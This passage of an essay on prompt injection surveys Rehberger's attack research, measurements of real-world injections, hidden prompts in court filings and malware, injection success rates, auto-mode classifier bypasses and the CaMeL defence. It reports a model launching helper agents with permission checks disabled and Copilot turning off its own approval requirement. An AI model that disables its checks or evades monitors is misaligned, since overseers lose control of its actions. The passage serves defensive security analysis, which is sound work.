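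Categories also overlap in PIAtlas, since most attacks combine several techniques. It doesn't account for severity either. An instruction to install malware and an instruction to write in rhyme belong together if they are built the same way, and SpAIware's use of memory counts only as another means of delivery. Because PIAtlas classifies the text that goes into a model, it has no category for the browser flaw at DeepSeek or the way the terminal acts on control codes, which are among the few weaknesses in the paper that developers can fix completely.

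### Injections in real use in 2026

Rehberger's cases are demonstrations by a researcher, so they can't show what people use prompt injection for. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses on the public web for 3,963 phrases that suggest prompt injection, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They found 12,075 injections on 285 sites, or about one site in 87,000. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections.

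The table gives their count for each purpose and the closest match in Rehberger's scheme. Some injections have more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Injections | Closest property |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade an AI system | 8,894 | Integrity or availability |
| Protect the site's own data | 4,093 | None |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | None |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | Unclear |
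| Improve someone's reputation | 1,521 | Integrity |
| Extract private data | 13 | Confidentiality |

Most of the disruptive injections are instructions to produce garbage, such as random numbers. Following them corrupts the answer and deprives the user of a useful one, so they fit integrity and availability equally well. The protective injections fit none of the three categories, because the triad doesn't specify whose information is at stake. A site owner who tells AI systems not to reuse people's biographies is trying to protect confidentiality by interfering with somebody else's software.

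Only 13 of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found sought private data, while half of Rehberger's scenarios concern confidentiality. This doesn't mean Rehberger exaggerated the danger, because Khodayari and colleagues searched public pages and his most serious attacks on Copilot arrived by email. A search for known phrases will also miss attackers who avoid them. Few of the injections they found would have worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact.

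Companies have also begun to plant memories, as Rehberger did with ChatGPT. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a user clicks the button, it sends their assistant a prompt meant to make it remember the company as a trusted source and favour that company in later answers. This is a clear integrity attack, and the user may never notice it.

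Litigants have tried to influence courts in a similar way. On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, penalised two lawyers for a hidden prompt in a filing. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* calls this the country's first public precedent. OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026) names Galileu, an AI system used by the labour court, as the target. Galileu detected a lawyer in Bahia trying the same thing, according to OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System in Bahia* (2026).

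In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid tiny white text in a motion, directing any AI system that read it to agree with him. He hid more text in later filings, even after the judge had called a hearing about it. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the decision of 6 August at length. The hidden text influenced no ruling because the judge did not rely on AI to read filings, but he was still punished for the attempt by being made to file on paper. The injection was aimed at integrity, but it would fit no category if classified by its effect. The judge also distinguished it from hallucination, since requiring lawyers to verify AI output does not stop someone from corrupting the input. Hidden text may still influence other courts. Masnick and Moody, in *Prompt injection stories*, report that when lawyers tested hidden text on AI models, some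 models flagged it and others did not.

Malware authors also interfere with AI, because security analysts increasingly use LLMs to examine suspicious programs. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac program containing 38 fake system messages, which report crashes, full disks and expired logins to get an LLM to stop its analysis. SentinelLABS links the program to North Korea with high confidence. Check Point Research found a cruder example in 2025, apparently a proof of concept.

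The fake messages are aimed at the availability of the analyst's tool, but the program's purpose is to steal passwords and browser data. Classified by method, the messages match PIAtlas's structural spoofing class, in which text imitates a more trusted source. That label is the most useful to someone building an analysis tool because it identifies the boundary the tool has to protect. SentinelLABS studied the program's code without running it and does not report that the messages stopped any AI tool.

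## The argument for treating model output as untrusted

A malware analyst's tool and an email assistant share a weakness, since both read text from people who may want to control the result. Rehberger concludes in *Trust No AI* that developers can't trust what a model writes after reading such text. The argument has four steps:

1. An LLM application puts trusted and untrusted text into the same prompt.
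2. No known method reliably stops the untrusted text from steering the model.
3. Whoever supplied that text may therefore determine the output.
4. Software that receives the output should give it no more trust than the least trusted text in the prompt.

The last step can be written as t(output) ≤ min(t(s), t(u), t(d)), where t(x) is how far the developer trusts a piece of text x, and s, u and d are the system prompt, the user's message and the outside data. If an assistant summarises a stranger's email, the software should handle the summary as if the stranger had written it. Kenneth Biba proposed a similar rule for computer systems in the 1970s, under which a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level of trust.

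The third step is only that an attacker *may* determine the output. Most email summaries are fine, but the software can't detect which ones an attacker has influenced. The fourth step is a judgement about risk, so it matters more for a program that can send money than for one that only writes poems.

The formula sets an upper limit, because output can be unsafe even when every input is trustworthy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in very rare cases, the model launched helper agents with their permission checks disabled. No attacker was involved, and the model did this to finish the user's task.

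### From the 2023 post to the 2025 essay

Rehberger had reached this conclusion well before the paper. In 2023 he built a Discord chatbot and an assistant that wrote commands for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. Embrace the Red's *Don't blindly trust LLM responses. Threats to chatbots* draws on that experience and treats all model output as untrusted data. The danger depends on where the application puts the output, which can run as code on a web page, change a database query, or execute as a command in a shell.

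Web developers already knew those risks, but chat applications added some less familiar ones. A response might tag everyone in a channel, or contain text that the chatbot's software treats as a command. Rehberger suggested replacing the model with a stand-in that returns random responses and watching how the application behaves. This test can find flaws in the application without anyone fooling a model.

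*Trust No AI* extended the warning about untrusted model output beyond developers to users and agents. Rehberger's December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, added that access checks and encoding must come after the model produces its output.

### One summary, three destinations

Suppose an assistant summarises an email from outside the company. The application shows the summary on a web page, posts it in the team's chat, and passes it to a tool that can send mail. Each of these three destinations needs its own control.

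| Destination | What a hostile summary could do | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Run code in the reader's browser, or load an image that carries data away | Encode the summary as text and allow images only from approved servers |
| Chat message | Leak data through a link preview, alert the whole company, or trigger a command | Switch off previews and group mentions, and never run message text as a command |
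| Mail tool | Send private data to the attacker | Check the recipient against a list the user controls, and show the user the full message before sending |

A single filter directly after the model couldn't do all of this. Encoding makes code harmless on a web page but can leave a web address intact, and the chat application would still fetch it. Neither encoding nor disabling previews would stop the mail tool from sending an ordinary-looking message to the wrong person.

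The developer could instead write a rule in the system prompt against emailing strangers, but the model may not follow it. After testing GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to prioritize such rules, Rehberger concluded in July 2024 that "system instructions are still not a security boundary" (quoted by Willison). But nothing in the email can change a recipient list in the mail tool.

These controls limit what the summary can do, but they don't ensure that it is accurate. A hostile email could still send the team to the wrong restaurant.

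### Coding agents that acted on their own output

The argument is harder to apply to agents that write software, because their output often becomes an action before anyone reads it. These agents read code and bug reports from strangers, and they can run commands on a developer's computer. They were the subject of Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs in August 2025. Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, covering products such as GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor, Devin, Google Jules and Amazon Q Developer.

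Rehberger's paper *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) brings together the findings of a project that documented more than two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities. Some let an attacker steal data without the user clicking anything, run code on the user's machine, or plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory.

In the recurring pattern Rehberger calls the "AI Kill Chain", injected text reaches the agent, the agent acts on it with the user's authority, and a tool runs without approval. Developers can't reliably prevent the first stage, but they can limit the agent's authority and decide which tools need approval. *Agentic ProbLLMs* blames design failures at these later stages, including weak isolation, missing human approval, and reliance on the model's output as a security control.

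GitHub Copilot shows why that reliance is dangerous. In *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, Rehberger (2026) describes how Copilot could edit its own settings and turn off the requirement that users approve its actions. Microsoft patched this in August 2025. Rehberger then showed that two agents on the same computer could change each other's settings. He expects this to be harder to fix, because each vendor usually looks after only its own agent.

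Some vendors fixed the flaws quickly and assigned them CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, while others were slow or did nothing. xAI had been similarly dismissive in 2024, when it closed all of Rehberger's reports about its chatbot Grok as "Informational".

The December 2025 essay attributes this tolerance to "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase for the way an organisation gets used to breaking its own safety rules when nothing goes wrong, as NASA did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger's warning that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

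The comparison explains how a vendor could become careless, but it can't show how likely a disaster is. A vendor might also have relaxed its checks because its models had improved. Someone has to attack the system and measure the results to tell carelessness from a justified change.

### Warning labels

Vendors usually warn that AI makes mistakes, and someone might argue that this is enough because adults can decide for themselves how much to rely on a chatbot.

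A label only helps when a person reads the output and can judge it. In the email example, it might make someone check the restaurant's name. It wouldn't stop a browser from running code or a chat application from fetching a link, and the mail tool may act before anyone sees the summary. Coding agents often run many commands between human checks.

A label also leaves users to protect themselves, even though they can't see how the application handles the output. The developer is better placed to act, because fixing an encoding flaw protects every user. *Agentic ProbLLMs* criticises vendors for shifting responsibility to users in this way. Labels are still useful against false statements.

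### Newer models that resist most injections

The second step of the argument has faced more challenges as models have improved. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) quotes Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, as saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack".

Published tests show low attack success rates for some systems. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from October 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives results from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic paid to test Claude Code and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The tests used different attacks, so the table can't be used to rank models across sources.

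| Model and setting | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% | Anthropic |
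| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review | 5.83% | Anthropic |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, auto mode | 0 of 720 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct injection | 0.01% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect injection | 2.87% | Cross |

GPT-6 Sol resists direct injection much better than indirect injection, which nearly all of Rehberger's cases involve. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap in the earlier GPT-5.6. A failure rate of 2.87% means that about one attack in 35 succeeds. If real attacks succeeded that often, someone who sent hostile emails to a thousand employees could expect about 29 successes.

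Repeated attempts also help an attacker, but less than they would if the attempts were independent. If every attempt on Opus 4.6's graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached a success rate of about 79% after eight attempts. They needed about 200, probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. It also reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, which an attacker could try to exploit.

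How much these rates mean depends on how hard the attackers tried. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which typically used a fixed set of attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

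The 720 attempts on Claude were a less demanding test. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The newer models resisted these attacks, but the test didn't measure how the models would perform against someone who had spent weeks studying them.

The defences tested in the 2025 study were mostly research proposals built on earlier models, so the 90% figure doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed against a model released in late 2026. PromptArmor's more recent *FrontierBreach*, a test based on realistic business tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells AI security services and has a commercial interest in finding such attacks, but it uses fixed rules to check whether each attack succeeded.

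The second step therefore still holds, because it requires only that no method works *reliably*. But lower success rates change what developers can reasonably allow. A company might let a strong model edit draft documents without supervision, since someone can undo a bad edit. But it would gain almost nothing by removing output encoding, which takes little effort and works however the attacker words the text.

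### Confirmation requests and automatic checks

User confirmation is more disruptive to people, and an agent that stops before every command can't work alone for hours. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

To measure how well people review permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

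Testers working on an artificial project may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. But the drop over a session is hard to explain unless the requests themselves wore people down. Users were much more careful with larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude proposed. Developers could therefore ask for approval less often, at points where a refusal would change something important.

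Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a separate classifier checks each tool call and blocks actions it judges risky. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. For many users it's clearly better than approving everything by reflex.

But the classifier can also make mistakes. Rehberger pointed out in the 2023 post that a "supervisor" watching a conversation has the same problems as the chatbot. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, designed attacks to defeat auto mode, and the classifier missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

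On 26 August 2026 Rehberger reported getting harmful code past Claude Code's auto mode in 60–80% of a small number of runs. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, says the response to the report was to recommend isolating the agent through the operating system and controlling its network access. Rehberger similarly advised running unattended agents in a container or virtual machine, with restricted network access and someone monitoring them, and without access to home directories or cloud credentials.

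Isolation limits the damage no matter how an attacker fools the agent. Willison noted that Rehberger's August attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed hidden instructions, so a perfect injection filter would not have stopped it. But an agent without network access can't download the software it needs. Developers can allow access to specific sites, though each one may give an attacker another way to get data out.

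### CaMeL and guarantees by design

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich have shown that a system can offer firm guarantees even if its model remains vulnerable. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described their design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It separates planning from reading:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program to carry it out.
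2. A quarantined model reads the outside text and extracts or summarises information. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against a security policy. It can then allow the call, block it or ask the user.

Suppose the user asks CaMeL to summarise the outside email and send the summary to a colleague, Ana. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the email, gets a summary from the quarantined model and sends it to Ana's address. Hostile text in the email can't add another recipient or another step, because the model that wrote the program never received it. If the user instead asked for a reply to an address given in the email, the software would label the address as coming from an untrusted source, and the policy could require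 confirmation.

CaMeL is compatible with Rehberger's statement that prompt injection has no deterministic fix. It deterministically controls which actions outside text can cause, much as a parameterised query controls what a username can do to a database, but an attacker can still fool the quarantined model. CaMeL's design assumes this may happen and limits what the resulting output can do, as Rehberger wants developers to do with all model output. In his conclusion, he also asks developers to document the security guarantees their applications can make, and CaMeL shows that such guarantees can be substantial.

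The protection reduces what an agent can do, though only slightly in the published test. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing agents against prompt injection, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and users will face frequent confirmation requests if these are too strict.

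CaMeL's guarantees cover actions and the movement of data, not the truth of what the model writes. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that an email could still make the assistant produce a false summary. CaMeL would still deliver that summary, though only to Ana.
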